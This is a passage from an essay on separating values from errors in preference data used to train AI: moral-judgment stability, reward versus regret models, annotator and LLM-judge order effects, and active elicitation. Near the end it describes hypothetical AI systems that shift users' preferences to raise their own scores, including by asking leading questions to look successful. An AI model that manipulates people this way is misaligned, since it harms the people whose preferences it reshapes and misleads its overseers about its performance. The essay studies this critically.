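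| Side-by-side judgment | Here are both cases. Do they deserve the same verdict? | If she still separates them, the difference probably matters to her | Comparison can exaggerate a small difference, or make her hide one she cares about. The order of the cases may also affect her answer |
| Reversal | You oppose more of this. Would less be better? | A good reason for the present level counts against status quo bias | The present level may be best for reasons she can't state, or she may invent a reason afterwards |
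| Double reversal | If events had already brought about the change, would you undo it? | If she would undo it, or can say why the path matters, her objection isn't just a dislike of change | The argument assumes that the same result has the same value however it came about |

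## Studies of judgments collected to train AI systems

Surveys that collect moral judgments for AI systems almost always ask each question once, so respondents have no chance to correct their answers, and researchers can't tell whether those answers would have been the same on another day. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* by asking the same people the same questions over two weeks.

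### One kidney and two patients

Participants chose which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. In the larger of two studies, each session had 60 such choices, and six of the pairs came back twice in every session, for up to ten sessions. The researchers swapped the patients between left and right and reordered their features, but the patients themselves stayed the same. This was one of the harder pairs:

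| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 25 | 20 |
| Elderly dependents | 2 | 1 |
| Years on the waiting list | 5 | 7 |
| Weekly hours of work afterwards | 10 | 30 |
| Weight | Normal | Overweight |

People chose patient A 63% of the time overall, but the average participant departed from their usual answer about 14% of the time. In both studies, this rate was between 10 and 14% for pairs that divided people, and 1% or less for pairs on which nearly everyone agreed. Only five of the 52 people in the larger study answered each of the six pairs the same way every time.

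Careless clicking doesn't explain these changes well. Participants had to confirm each choice in a window, and they went back less than 2% of the time. They also took longer over their unusual answers. For one pair, these took an average of 13.7 seconds, compared with 9.1 for their usual answers. Participants changed their answers most often when the weights they seemed to give each feature made the two patients almost equal.

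Someone who finds two patients equally deserving can pick one on Monday and the other on Thursday without making a mistake. Boerstler and colleagues accept this, but point out that the patients would care which one was picked. Because the layout changed along with the day, the rates at which people changed their choices don't show how much of the change came from presentation order.

The researchers also trained a statistical model on each session's answers and compared the models' predictions. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs, while models of different people agreed on about 73%. Some of the disagreement comes from the method, so these figures don't directly measure how much more people agree with themselves than with strangers. When the researchers simulated people who always followed a fixed list of rules, models from different sessions still agreed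 only 89% of the time.

### Changed answers and changed methods

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a similar study with many more people. They analysed 404 participants who completed at least three of five sessions, usually about two days apart. Each session again had 60 comparisons, and the same six pairs appeared twice in every session. The descriptions now covered eight features per patient.

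One of the study's two measures of stability was response stability, which is how often a person gives her most common answer when the same pair of patients is repeated. Someone who picks the same patient eight times out of ten scores 0.8. On average, people changed their answers 6 to 20% of the time, and they did so more often when the features did not all favor the same patient.

Model stability is about whether a person seems to decide in the same way each time. For each session, the researchers fitted a simple model that predicts her choices from the patients' features. They then had the models from two sessions judge 10,000 random pairs, and measured how far their agreement exceeded chance. If the models agree on 85% of pairs and chance alone would give 50%, the score is

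$$\frac{0.85 - 0.50}{1 - 0.50} = 0.7.$$

This score fell slightly as the time between sessions grew. Keswani and colleagues split people at the median of each measure, giving four groups.

| | Model stays similar | Model changes more |
|---|---|---|
| **Answers mostly stay the same** | 147 people | 49 people |
| **Answers change more** | 55 people | 153 people |

They then trained AI models to predict people's choices. When each person had her own neural network, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the 153 least stable people than for the 147 most stable. The gap was only 5 points for a version of GPT-2, an early language model, trained on everyone's answers together, but this model made more errors in every group. The personal models for the least stable people also usually became less accurate as those people made more choices after training.

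Some of the 16-point gap is unavoidable. If a woman gives her usual answer to a pair 80% of the time, a system that always predicts that answer will be wrong 20% of the time. It can still be a good guide to what she values.

Changes in the fitted models are also hard to interpret. If someone answers close cases at random, the model fitted to her answers will differ somewhat from session to session, even if her views never change. The two kinds of stability were in fact strongly correlated (0.65).

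### Tired or settled

In both groups whose answers mostly stayed the same, people relied on fewer factors as the sessions went on. A participant might start by weighing dependents, drinking and years on the waiting list, and end up considering little besides the years of life gained.

A participant's verdict on a pair can depend on how many pairs he has already judged. Keswani and colleagues offer two explanations. He may be tired and looking only at the most important feature to save effort, in which case the change is an error and an AI system should learn from his earlier, more careful answers. Or making many choices may have taught him what he cares about, in which case the system should learn from his later answers.

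The people who kept using many factors are just as hard to classify. They may not have formed a view yet, or they may think each decision about a kidney deserves a fresh look at every factor.

Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell from choices alone why someone changed, even when they follow the same person for days. They call this a fundamental limitation of learning from choices and ask for data on people's reasoning. Their conclusion agrees with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, since the tired man and the settled man could make the same choices.

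Timing might still help distinguish a settled view from ordinary tiredness. The sessions lasted about 22 minutes, so tiredness should build up within a session and fade before the next, while a settled view should carry over. But boredom with the whole survey could carry over too.

Researchers often discard unstable answers, which can change the results a great deal. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent annotators from existing data. This reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and shifted average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Removing any group of annotators would reverse some close majorities, so inconsistency may not explain all of these changes.

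Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish answers from people who have no opinion from answers that reflect a real but unstable preference formed on the spot. They would exclude the first kind or give it less weight, and interpret the second with caution. To tell the two apart, they check whether answers stay the same when the item is repeated later, reworded, or presented in a different order.

These checks can catch a rater who is guessing, but they are less useful against a steady bias. A juror who always favours late performances would look consistent if she heard the recordings again in the same order, but shuffling them would reveal her bias.

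### Two ways to compare routes

People judged the kidney patients from complete descriptions, but a robot or software agent acts over time. People who train such systems often watch two short segments of behaviour and say which they prefer. Learning from these preferences requires an assumption about how people made the comparison.

Most algorithms assume that people add up the rewards within each stretch and tend to prefer the larger sum. If $G(\sigma)$ is the sum for stretch $\sigma$, then

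$$P(\sigma_1 \text{ preferred to } \sigma_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(G(\sigma_1) - G(\sigma_2))}}.$$

An alternative is that people judge by regret, meaning how far each stretch falls short of the best possible decisions. Let $V^*(s)$ be the best total still available from state $s$. If chance plays no part, then

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(\text{start}) - \big[\,G(\sigma) + V^*(\text{end})\,\big],$$

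and people tend to prefer the stretch with less regret.

This example is simplified from *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025). A delivery vehicle loses 1 point per move, gains 1 per coin, and gains 50 for reaching its goal. It starts six moves from the goal, so the most it can earn is $50 - 6 = 44$. On one route it drives three moves away from the goal and collects three coins, and on the other it drives three moves straight towards the goal.

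| | Coin route | Direct route |
|---|---|---|
| Summed reward so far | $3 - 3 = 0$ | $-3$ |
| Best total still available | $50 - 9 = 41$ | $50 - 3 = 47$ |
| Regret | $44 - (0 + 41) = 3$ | $44 - (-3 + 47) = 0$ |

Someone who compares sums will choose the coin route about 95% of the time, while someone who compares regret will do so about 5% of the time.

An algorithm that assumes the wrong model can reach an absurd conclusion. Suppose a woman judges by regret and prefers the direct route, but the algorithm assumes that she compares sums. If it is given the penalty for moving and has to estimate $c$, the value of a coin to her, it will infer that $3c - 3 < -3$, so $c < 0$, which means that she dislikes coins.

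Earlier research that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite found that regret fits people's comparisons better than summed reward. But neither model depends much on history. Summed reward is the same whatever the order of the good and bad steps, and regret also takes into account only where the steps lead and what the best alternative was. Either model could account for an applicant's objection to a missing hearing only if the state recorded whether the hearing took place, perhaps through a reward machine.

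Regret also depends on what the judge expects to happen next. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, apply a version of regret to chatbots' written reasoning. They argue, mainly from earlier psychology, that someone reading half a solution imagines how it will continue and compares it with what the chatbot could have written instead. She may like a step that has achieved nothing yet because it seems likely to help later, and change her mind if she expects a mistake further on. Her preference could then rest on a bad forecast, like the preference for the quick road along the cliff in the study by Dandekar and colleagues.

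Showing people complete journeys is one way to avoid choosing between the models. If both routes above continue to the goal as efficiently as possible, the coin route earns 41 in total and the direct route earns 44, so both models favour the direct route by 3. Partly for this reason, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, ask for comparisons of whole trajectories. Such comparisons make a wrong model of the person less harmful, but it is hard to tell from a single verdict on a long journey which part she objected to.

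### Training people to fit the model

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained people to judge the way an algorithm assumes they do, rather than adapting the algorithm to people, as researchers usually try to do. They taught participants the scoring rules of the delivery game, then trained some to compare stretches by summed reward and others by regret. The trained participants learned to calculate the relevant number, practised with feedback, and then judged 50 pairs of routes. Each group had only ten people, but both kinds of training clearly moved their answers towards the intended model.

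Better conformity didn't always help the algorithm. It learned good reward functions more often from people trained to use regret than from untrained people, but it did comparatively poorly with people trained to use summed reward. The researchers attribute the poor results to the difficulty of recovering rewards from sums, even when people do compare sums.

The training also transferred unevenly. In a further experiment, participants trained on the delivery game judged routes in a new game about a spaceship. Those who had learned to compare sums still did so more than untrained people, but those who had learned to calculate regret made judgments that fitted the regret model no better than untrained people's, which already fitted it fairly well. The researchers suspect that calculating regret tired the participants out.

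A milder method changed only the question. Some people were asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and others "Which path reflects better decision-making?", while a control group was asked which path they preferred. The first wording produced a small but statistically significant shift towards summed reward, and the second produced no significant shift. In a version of the game with random events, a question designed to favour a third model instead produced a statistically significant shift towards regret.

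Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they aren't trying to change what people want, only how they express it. This is plausible in the delivery game, because the experimenters had told everyone what coins and goals were worth. A participant who preferred the coin route because she overlooked the distance to the goal was making a mistake by the game's rules, and training her to notice the distance would correct it.

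But these participants were applying values that the researchers had given them, so the experiment can't show what training does to values people already have. Suppose a city trains raters to score permit decisions by adding up costs and benefits from a fixed list that leaves out hearings. A rater who used to mark down permit refusals made without a hearing would learn to stop. Her ratings would fit the algorithm's model better, but the algorithm couldn't learn from them that she cared about hearings. Training contest jurors to ignore the running order would also improve the fit, but most people would welcome that change.

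A better fit therefore doesn't show whether training removed an error or replaced a value. It would help to know whether the raters, once they understood both methods, preferred the judgments they made after training.

People may also adjust their answers without being trained to. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies by Lauren Treiman and co-authors in which people who believed their answers would train an AI system sometimes overrode their own judgment to teach it a norm. Those answers may express what people want from the system better than their ordinary choices do, but an algorithm that treats them as ordinary choices will misinterpret them.

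### Order effects in human annotation

Most recent evidence on how order affects human annotators is a by-product of other projects. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) describes an annotator who scored texts by how subjective they were. After several highly subjective texts in a row, this annotator felt more sensitive to objectivity and tended to give the next text a lower score. This is only one person's impression, but the paper cites earlier studies that reported similar effects in ratings of emotional intensity, product reviews and hate speech.

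Annotators' habits can also change as they work. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three people labelled the sentiment of tweets, and their runs of identical labels grew longer from batch to batch. The typical time per tweet fell from about 20 seconds to under 9. This could be due to fatigue or practice. Annotators spent about as long on tweets they disagreed on as on those they agreed on, and the paper concludes that speed and quality changed independently.

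A third project, *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), studied a rhetorical habit in research papers and included hidden repeats. One annotator kept the same label for 61 of 80 repeated items and the other for 67 of 80. The second annotator also called more items annoying in the second batch, on a different day, although the rate was flat within each batch. Because the items came in random order, such a shift affects every category about equally, so comparisons between categories are safer than the overall rate.

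Good evidence on whether people favour the answer they see first is harder to find. *PerSo* (2026), a test of judgments about persuasion, reports how often its human annotators chose each position. But the correct answer was second in most of the items they saw, so annotators who answered correctly would appear to prefer the second position.

Researchers have also built the peak-end rule into their methods. In *PREFAB*, Moon, Melhart and colleagues (2026) ask people to label their emotions only around the moments of a recorded video game where a model predicts a sharp change, and software fills in the rest. This saves work, and a study with 25 people found no loss of quality. However, a player would have little chance to report a long, flat stretch of boredom, even if it mattered to her.

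Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, apply a similar idea to 876 cases where people interrupted a robot to correct it. One hypothesis is that the robot's behaviour seems to improve up to a peak and then worsen until the person steps in. Even if this describes the corrections well, it needn't reflect a bias, because people have good reason to interrupt a robot that starts well and then goes wrong.

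### Language models as judges

Developers increasingly use language models instead of people to compare answers, and the evidence on the effect of position is much better for models. A researcher can show a model the same two answers in both orders and see whether it picks the same answer or the same position each time. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), model judges chose the first position both times in 15.0% of comparisons and the second position both times in 4.2%, so position decided almost a fifth of their verdicts. The effect was largest for two small open models.

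*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found that position decided between 8% and 84% of items, depending on the model, with a median of 40%. In *PerSo*, 12 of the 15 models chose the first option between 45% and 58% of the time. These nearly even splits don't rule out position effects, because a model that favors the first slot on some items and the second on others can also end up near 50%.

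*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports that an answer's position matters most when the answers are close in quality. People wavered over kidney patients in much the same circumstances, but a model's wavering follows a feature that researchers can identify and control.

The order of the questions can also affect judgments. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) had models score summaries of business ventures on eight criteria, then reversed the order of the criteria. The reversal significantly shifted GPT-5's scores on five criteria and the older GPT-4o's scores on all eight.

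These are clearer cases of error than the philosophers' verdicts on the runaway boxcar. The philosophers rated one case before seeing the next, so they could have learned something in between. A model judge receives both answers, or the whole business summary, before it gives a verdict, so changing the order adds no evidence about which answer is better.

Developers can average a judge's verdicts over both orders, or reward the judge for giving the same verdict in both. *One Bias After Another* tried removing information about position from reward models' internal calculations. This reduced the bias in many cases but did not eliminate it.

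There is much less evidence on whether model judges give weight to fair procedure. *LLMs on Trial* (2025) studies whether procedural facts influence models' legal judgments. For example, a model trained on court records might predict a harsher penalty just because a higher court handled the case. The paper treats this influence as a possible source of unfairness, and it is very different from giving weight to whether the defendant had a chance to speak.

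*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people on how to divide scarce goods. The models tended to favor stricter fairness than people did, behaved more selfishly, and were sensitive to how the researchers framed the information. Because the study is about who gets what, it doesn't show how a model would judge the same division after a fair procedure and after an unfair one.

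A direct test would give a model judge two accounts of the same permit refusal, one with a hearing and one without. If the model gave the refusal without a hearing a lower rating, it might be reproducing what people write about hearings, or it might be treating the lack of a hearing as evidence that the refusal was wrong. Stating in both accounts that the refusal was correct would test the second explanation.

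### What the training data leave out

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe the standard formulation, in which each record contains two stretches of behaviour and a label for the preferred one. For chatbots, the two stretches are usually answers to the same prompt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes such data as capturing a broad range of preferences through very limited interactions, and lists how repeated labelling affects people's preferences as an open question.

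A record in this format has no place for several facts that would help to separate values from errors.

| What the record leaves out | What nobody can check without it |
|---|---|
| Which option the rater saw first | Whether position swayed her |
| What she judged just before, and how long she had been working | Whether an earlier case, or tiredness, changed her standard |
| Her answer to the same question on another day | Whether her preference is stable |
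| What happened before the stretch of behaviour began | Whether she would object to how the outcome came about |

Researchers often shuffle the order of items, as Dandekar and colleagues did with their driving videos. Shuffling stops an order effect from consistently favouring one item, but it doesn't remove the effect from individual answers. Researchers can measure the effect afterwards only if they save the shuffled order.

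Event history gets into the data only if a study's designer includes it. The kidney studies did this well in some respects, because they told participants how long each patient had been waiting and, in some versions, about past crimes and drinking. A model trained on these choices can learn that people give more weight to seven years on the waiting list than to five, but not whether they would still do so if the hospital had never promised to respect the order of the list.

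## How a learning system could use these tests

Suppose an AI system that learns from ratings of permit decisions finds that raters give refusals lower marks when there was no hearing. The raters might value hearings, or they might be making a mistake. The system could assign a probability to each explanation and ask people questions until one becomes much more likely or further questions aren't worth asking. Most of the parts for such a system already exist, though researchers built them for other purposes.

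### Choosing what to ask

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, describe a robot that learns from a person's demonstrations how to carry a mug of coffee. The person steers carefully around a laptop but pays little attention to how close the mug gets to people. The robot keeps a probability distribution over reward functions, which represent what the person might want. It relies on what it learned about the laptop but treats how much the person cares about keeping the mug away from people as unknown. It then shows her two paths that differ in their distance from people, tells her to focus on that difference, and asks which she prefers. In simulations, starting from this corrected distribution beat the standard method by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions.

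The robot picks the question that should reduce its uncertainty most. If $w$ is what the person wants, $a$ is her answer and $H$ measures uncertainty in bits, it looks for the largest value of

$$I = H(w) - \mathbb{E}_a[H(w \mid a)].$$

For the permit ratings, $w$ is whether the concern about hearings is a value or an error. $I$ is then zero for any question that only asks raters to mark additional refusals with and without hearings, because raters would give the same marks in either case. The system needs questions that people would probably answer differently if they cared about hearings than if they didn't, such as the offers and comparisons in the experiments designed to separate values from mistakes.

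The robot also has to ignore things that don't matter, such as an apple on the table. A language model reads a description of the task and estimates which features are irrelevant, and the robot starts by giving those almost no weight. This is sensible for an apple, but if the language model listed hearings as irrelevant to the quality of a permit decision, the system would start out nearly certain that raters who cared about hearings were making a mistake. It might never correct this, because once the robot has told someone what to focus on, it assumes that nothing else affects her answer.

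Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, tested this kind of questioning on simulated people whose moral preferences changed partway through, whose answers were noisy, or who decided in a way the algorithm couldn't represent. Choosing questions carefully still helped when the changes or noise were small. It lost its advantage over random questions when the algorithm's model of the person was badly wrong, and sometimes did worse than random questions when preferences changed drastically and the cases had many features. Since people's verdicts on kidney patients waver from one day to the next, a system that learns moral judgments should probably include some random and repeated questions as a check.

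### Recording reasons

A rater could also say why she preferred something. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) collected 350 comparisons between paths for a simulated off-road robot. For each pair, the annotator chose a path and ticked reasons such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". They then trained a neural network to predict both the choices and the reasons.

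Nayak and colleagues used the learned rewards to train robots, and three annotators compared the robots' paths without knowing which was which. The table shows how often they preferred the robots from each kind of training.

| What the reward model learned from | Small weight on the learned reward | Larger weight |
|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 33% | 23% |
| Choices and reasons | 65% | 67% |
| Choices, with a penalty for large or jumpy rewards | 68% | 82% |
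| Choices and reasons, with the penalty | 67% | 80% |

Reasons helped a great deal compared with choices alone. But the penalty helped at least as much and required no extra work from the annotators. Combining reasons with the penalty made no clear difference to the annotators' preferences.

Raters' reasons may still be worth collecting for what they show about the rater. Someone who marks down a decision to refuse an application might tick "the applicant wasn't heard" or "the decision may be wrong". The second reason suggests that the rater treats a hearing as a sign of accuracy, so the system could give hearings less weight when the facts are already certain. But reason labels can't catch a bias that nobody notices. For example, a juror whose score was affected by a contestant playing last won't give that as a reason.

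A system can also propose the reasons itself. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. The choice fits both a preference for small classes and a preference for names early in the alphabet, but the student probably has only the first. The researchers had a language model list plausible considerations in a field, such as privacy and tradition for moral dilemmas. After each choice, their system stated three guesses about what the person preferred. Some people could keep or remove each guess, and others could change its strength.

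On moral dilemmas, letting people keep or remove guesses improved predictions of their other choices by 4.5 percentage points. On films, it did not improve predictions, but people still preferred the profiles that included their corrections. People may therefore endorse a description of themselves that predicts their choices no better than the uncorrected one.

Keeping a guess also leaves it unclear whether the guess describes a value or an error. A juror might keep the statement "you give higher marks to late performances" because it is true, and still wish that it weren't. A system should ask her both whether the running order influenced her and whether she wants it to. If she denies an influence that is clear from her scores, the system could show her the scores and ask again.

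### An example with invented numbers

Suppose the system starts with even odds that the raters' concern about hearings is a value, and can test this in two ways. It can show raters the same refusal with and without a hearing, side by side, and check whether they still mark the two differently. It can also ask them, before any new cases arrive, whether they want a rule that lowers the mark for refusing someone without a hearing. The numbers in this example are invented.

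| | Probability if the effect is a value | Probability if it is an error |
|---|---|---|
| Survives side-by-side comparison | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Raters endorse it in advance as a rule | 0.7 | 0.2 |

If the two results are independent once we know whether the effect is a value, then the probability that an effect which passes both tests is a value is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.7}{0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.3 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.28}{0.31} \approx 0.90.$$

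If it fails both, the same calculation gives $0.03/0.31 \approx 0.10$. If it passes one and fails the other, the results cancel out and the probability is 0.5 again.

What the system should do also depends on how bad each mistake would be. Let discarding a value cost 10 and keeping an error cost 2. If $p$ is the probability that the effect is a value, respecting it has an expected cost of $2(1-p)$ and discarding it has an expected cost of $10p$. Respecting it is better when

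$$2(1-p) < 10p, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \tfrac16.$$

So the system should respect the concern about hearings unless it fails both tests.

With these costs, neither test alone could change the system's decision. Without any tests, the system would respect the effect and face an expected cost of 1. Failing the comparison alone would lower $p$ to 0.22, and the raters declining to endorse the rule would alone lower it to 0.27. Both are above one sixth, so the system would still respect the effect. Using both tests reduces the expected cost to 0.74, so they are worth running only if their total cost to the raters is less than 0.26. If the effect passes the comparison, the system can skip the second question because no answer could bring $p$ below 0.5, although a system designed only to reduce its uncertainty would still ask it.

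Questions and tests can burden users. In simulations by Biechy and colleagues, the fastest test for confirmation bias took about 16 forced failures in a row, which they think would frustrate real users or drive them away. They also say that tests should never fabricate outcomes. It would be wrong for a city to deny people hearings just to see whether they minded, so it would mostly have to ask about past or hypothetical cases.

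### Where the value judgments enter

Researchers would have to estimate the numbers in the table before they could apply Bayes' rule. To find out how often values and errors survive comparison, they would need effects they had already sorted into values and errors. They could start with cases that hardly anyone disputes, such as the effect of running order in a contest, but disputed cases might behave differently. Observing more behaviour wouldn't remove the need to sort the cases first, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies.

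The threshold also depends on a judgment about which mistake is worse. The example treats discarding a value as five times as bad as keeping an error. A city that thought pointless hearings and the delays they cause were the more serious mistake might reverse that ratio. The threshold would then be five sixths, and the system would discard every effect that failed either test.

This approach also assumes that endorsement is evidence of a value. Someone who thinks people defend their biases as readily as their values would put the same number in both columns of the second row, so an endorsement would change nothing. If an error is a judgment that no good reason supports, even a sincere endorsement, like that of the man who queued for Tamiflu, may not show whether the judgment is a value or an error.

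### When two answers count as one

A rater who has just said that two refusals deserve different marks will probably endorse a rule that fits that verdict, if only to look consistent. Her endorsement may also reflect whatever influenced the verdict. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found in their first study of philosophers that the order of cases affected which principles they later endorsed, but their second study did not clearly show this effect.

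Suppose that each rater has a 50% chance of repeating her first answer, and otherwise answers with the probabilities in the table. If the effect is a value, it passes both tests with probability $0.8 \times (0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.7) = 0.68$. If it is an error, it passes both with probability $0.3 \times (0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.2) = 0.18$. The probability that an effect that passes both tests is a value is therefore $0.68/0.86 \approx 0.79$ instead of 0.90.

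| | Answers are independent | Half the second answers are repeats | All the second answers are repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes both tests | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Fails both tests | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.22 |

The 0.17 in the bottom row is just above the threshold of one sixth. A system that wrongly treated the answers as independent would discard an effect that it would keep respecting if it calculated correctly.

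Asking different raters the second question would stop people from repeating their first answers. But raters who share a bias will still tend to give the same answers, so a hundred raters provide fewer than a hundred independent tests.

### Questions that change people

The system's questions may also create the preferences it is trying to measure. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research showing that people often form preferences while answering, and that choosing something tends to make them like it more. This happens most when their initial preferences are weak or uncertain. A system that looks for informative questions may pick many of the cases people are unsure about, where answering is most likely to change their minds.

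The problem is worse if the system benefits from the change. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine that Bob's AI system can show him conspiracy theories. He would at first rate this at −100, but the theories change him, and from then on he rates seeing more of them at +100. If the system scores each step by what Bob wants at the time, turning him into a conspiracy theorist increases the total score by the third step.

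A permit system that had to keep applicants satisfied at low cost could similarly tell people that hearings are a formality until they stopped minding. The system in the invented example could also ask leading questions that made every effect pass both tests. It would then calculate a probability of 0.90 and an expected cost of about 0.19, down from the initial 1, and would appear to be doing much better without having learned anything.

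Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of defining what a system should aim for when people's preferences can change. They find that each one either risks encouraging undesirable influence or makes the system too cautious. For example, a system that always serves someone's original preferences may hold her to views she would have outgrown. Designers could instead treat one version of her preferences as correct, perhaps one without cognitive biases, but Carroll and colleagues point out that this requires a normative choice. One of their proposals allows influence only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person could come to have. Under that rule, the only acceptable policy in Bob's case is to do nothing.

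Designers could reduce the risk without settling which preferences should count. They could score the system on how well it predicts the answers of people it has never questioned, when someone else asks them in neutral words. Leading questions would then lower its score, unless the system could influence those people too. Designers could also show half the raters the proposed rule in reverse, as a rule that hearings should make no difference to the mark.

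### Reasons made up afterwards

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports an experiment in which 50 people compared pairs of chatbot answers. On four trials each, the page that asked for their reasons showed the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They noticed only 9% of these swaps. One participant chose an answer that connected the name "morning star" with the planet Venus, then praised the rejected answer, which claimed that Lucifer is a planet, as specific and accurate.

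If people can defend a choice they didn't make, they can presumably defend a bias, which is a serious problem for any system that relies on endorsement. But their reasons aren't worthless. Some participants gave reasons that fitted their original choice, even though they hadn't reported the swap. Participants also had little reason to care about the chatbot answers. Wu cites earlier research in which people noticed a third to a half of the swaps involving their own moral and political views, so people who care about hearings might be harder to fool.

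A system can also treat the reason someone gives for a judgment as a prediction and test it. If a juror says she marked a violinist down for wrong notes, the organisers can play her the same recording in a later slot. If her mark goes up, the wrong notes can't be the whole explanation. If an appeals officer says she wants hearings because they prevent mistakes, the system can show her a case in which the refusal was certainly correct and ask whether she still wants a hearing.

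Replacing people with language models wouldn't avoid the problem. Wu also tested older models, such as GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3, and explicitly pressured them to abandon their choices. The median model did so about 91% of the time.

### When groups disagree

Suppose 60% of residents endorse the rule about hearings and 40% reject it. Hearings may matter to some residents and not to others, so the system shouldn't conclude that there is a 60% chance that the effect is a value. The system could keep a separate estimate for each person, and the city could offer a hearing to anyone who asks for one. But hearings take officials' time, so people who don't want one may still have to wait longer for a decision.

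Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that giving everyone's answers equal weight isn't always fair or well informed. They suggest it may be better to give more weight to the people a decision affects most, who often know more about the possible harms. For permits, those people could be the applicants, the neighbours who would live beside the new building, or everyone else in the queue. Residents who disagree about hearings will probably also disagree about who is most affected.

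### Following the norms of a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would prefer AI systems to follow standards that suit their roles and that the people affected have negotiated, rather than try to satisfy the preferences they infer. A permit system might follow the rule that nobody is refused a permit without a hearing, and a contest system might have to ignore the running order. Neither system would need to work out whether a particular rater's habit was a value or an error.

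They think chatbot training already works partly like this. Developers often ask raters whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless, rather than whether they personally like it, so the ratings are evidence about how to apply a standard. On this view, a juror who favours late performances is applying the contest's standard badly, even if she sincerely prefers them.

Negotiating a standard also makes people say what they want the system to do. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) examined 94 papers about aligning AI with human values and found that most didn't define values and relied heavily on preferences as a substitute. Residents at a public meeting can debate a rule about hearings far more easily than the weights in a reward model. They can also agree on the rule while disagreeing about why hearings matter.

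However, they may not agree at all. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a system could then follow norms that people would hypothetically agree to, or that each group could use its own system where this does little harm to others. But what people would agree to depends partly on what they value, so to predict it, the system would again have to separate their values from their errors.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also leave open what makes an agreement fair. An agreement might be fair if everyone gains compared with a fair starting point, or each person might be owed a justification that nobody could reasonably reject. They add that talk of standards "we" would endorse means little without institutions that can represent the people affected.

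Even a fair agreement could contain a path-dependent error, such as keeping hearings a certain length only out of habit. Bostrom and Ord's reversal test could help people catch it.

Rules also leave gaps. If an official decides to refuse a permit before the hearing and then listens politely for 20 minutes, a rule that requires a hearing doesn't settle whether this one counts. It should count if people want hearings mainly for the chance to speak, but not if they want the official to consider what they say. The system would need to know why people value hearings in order to apply the rule.
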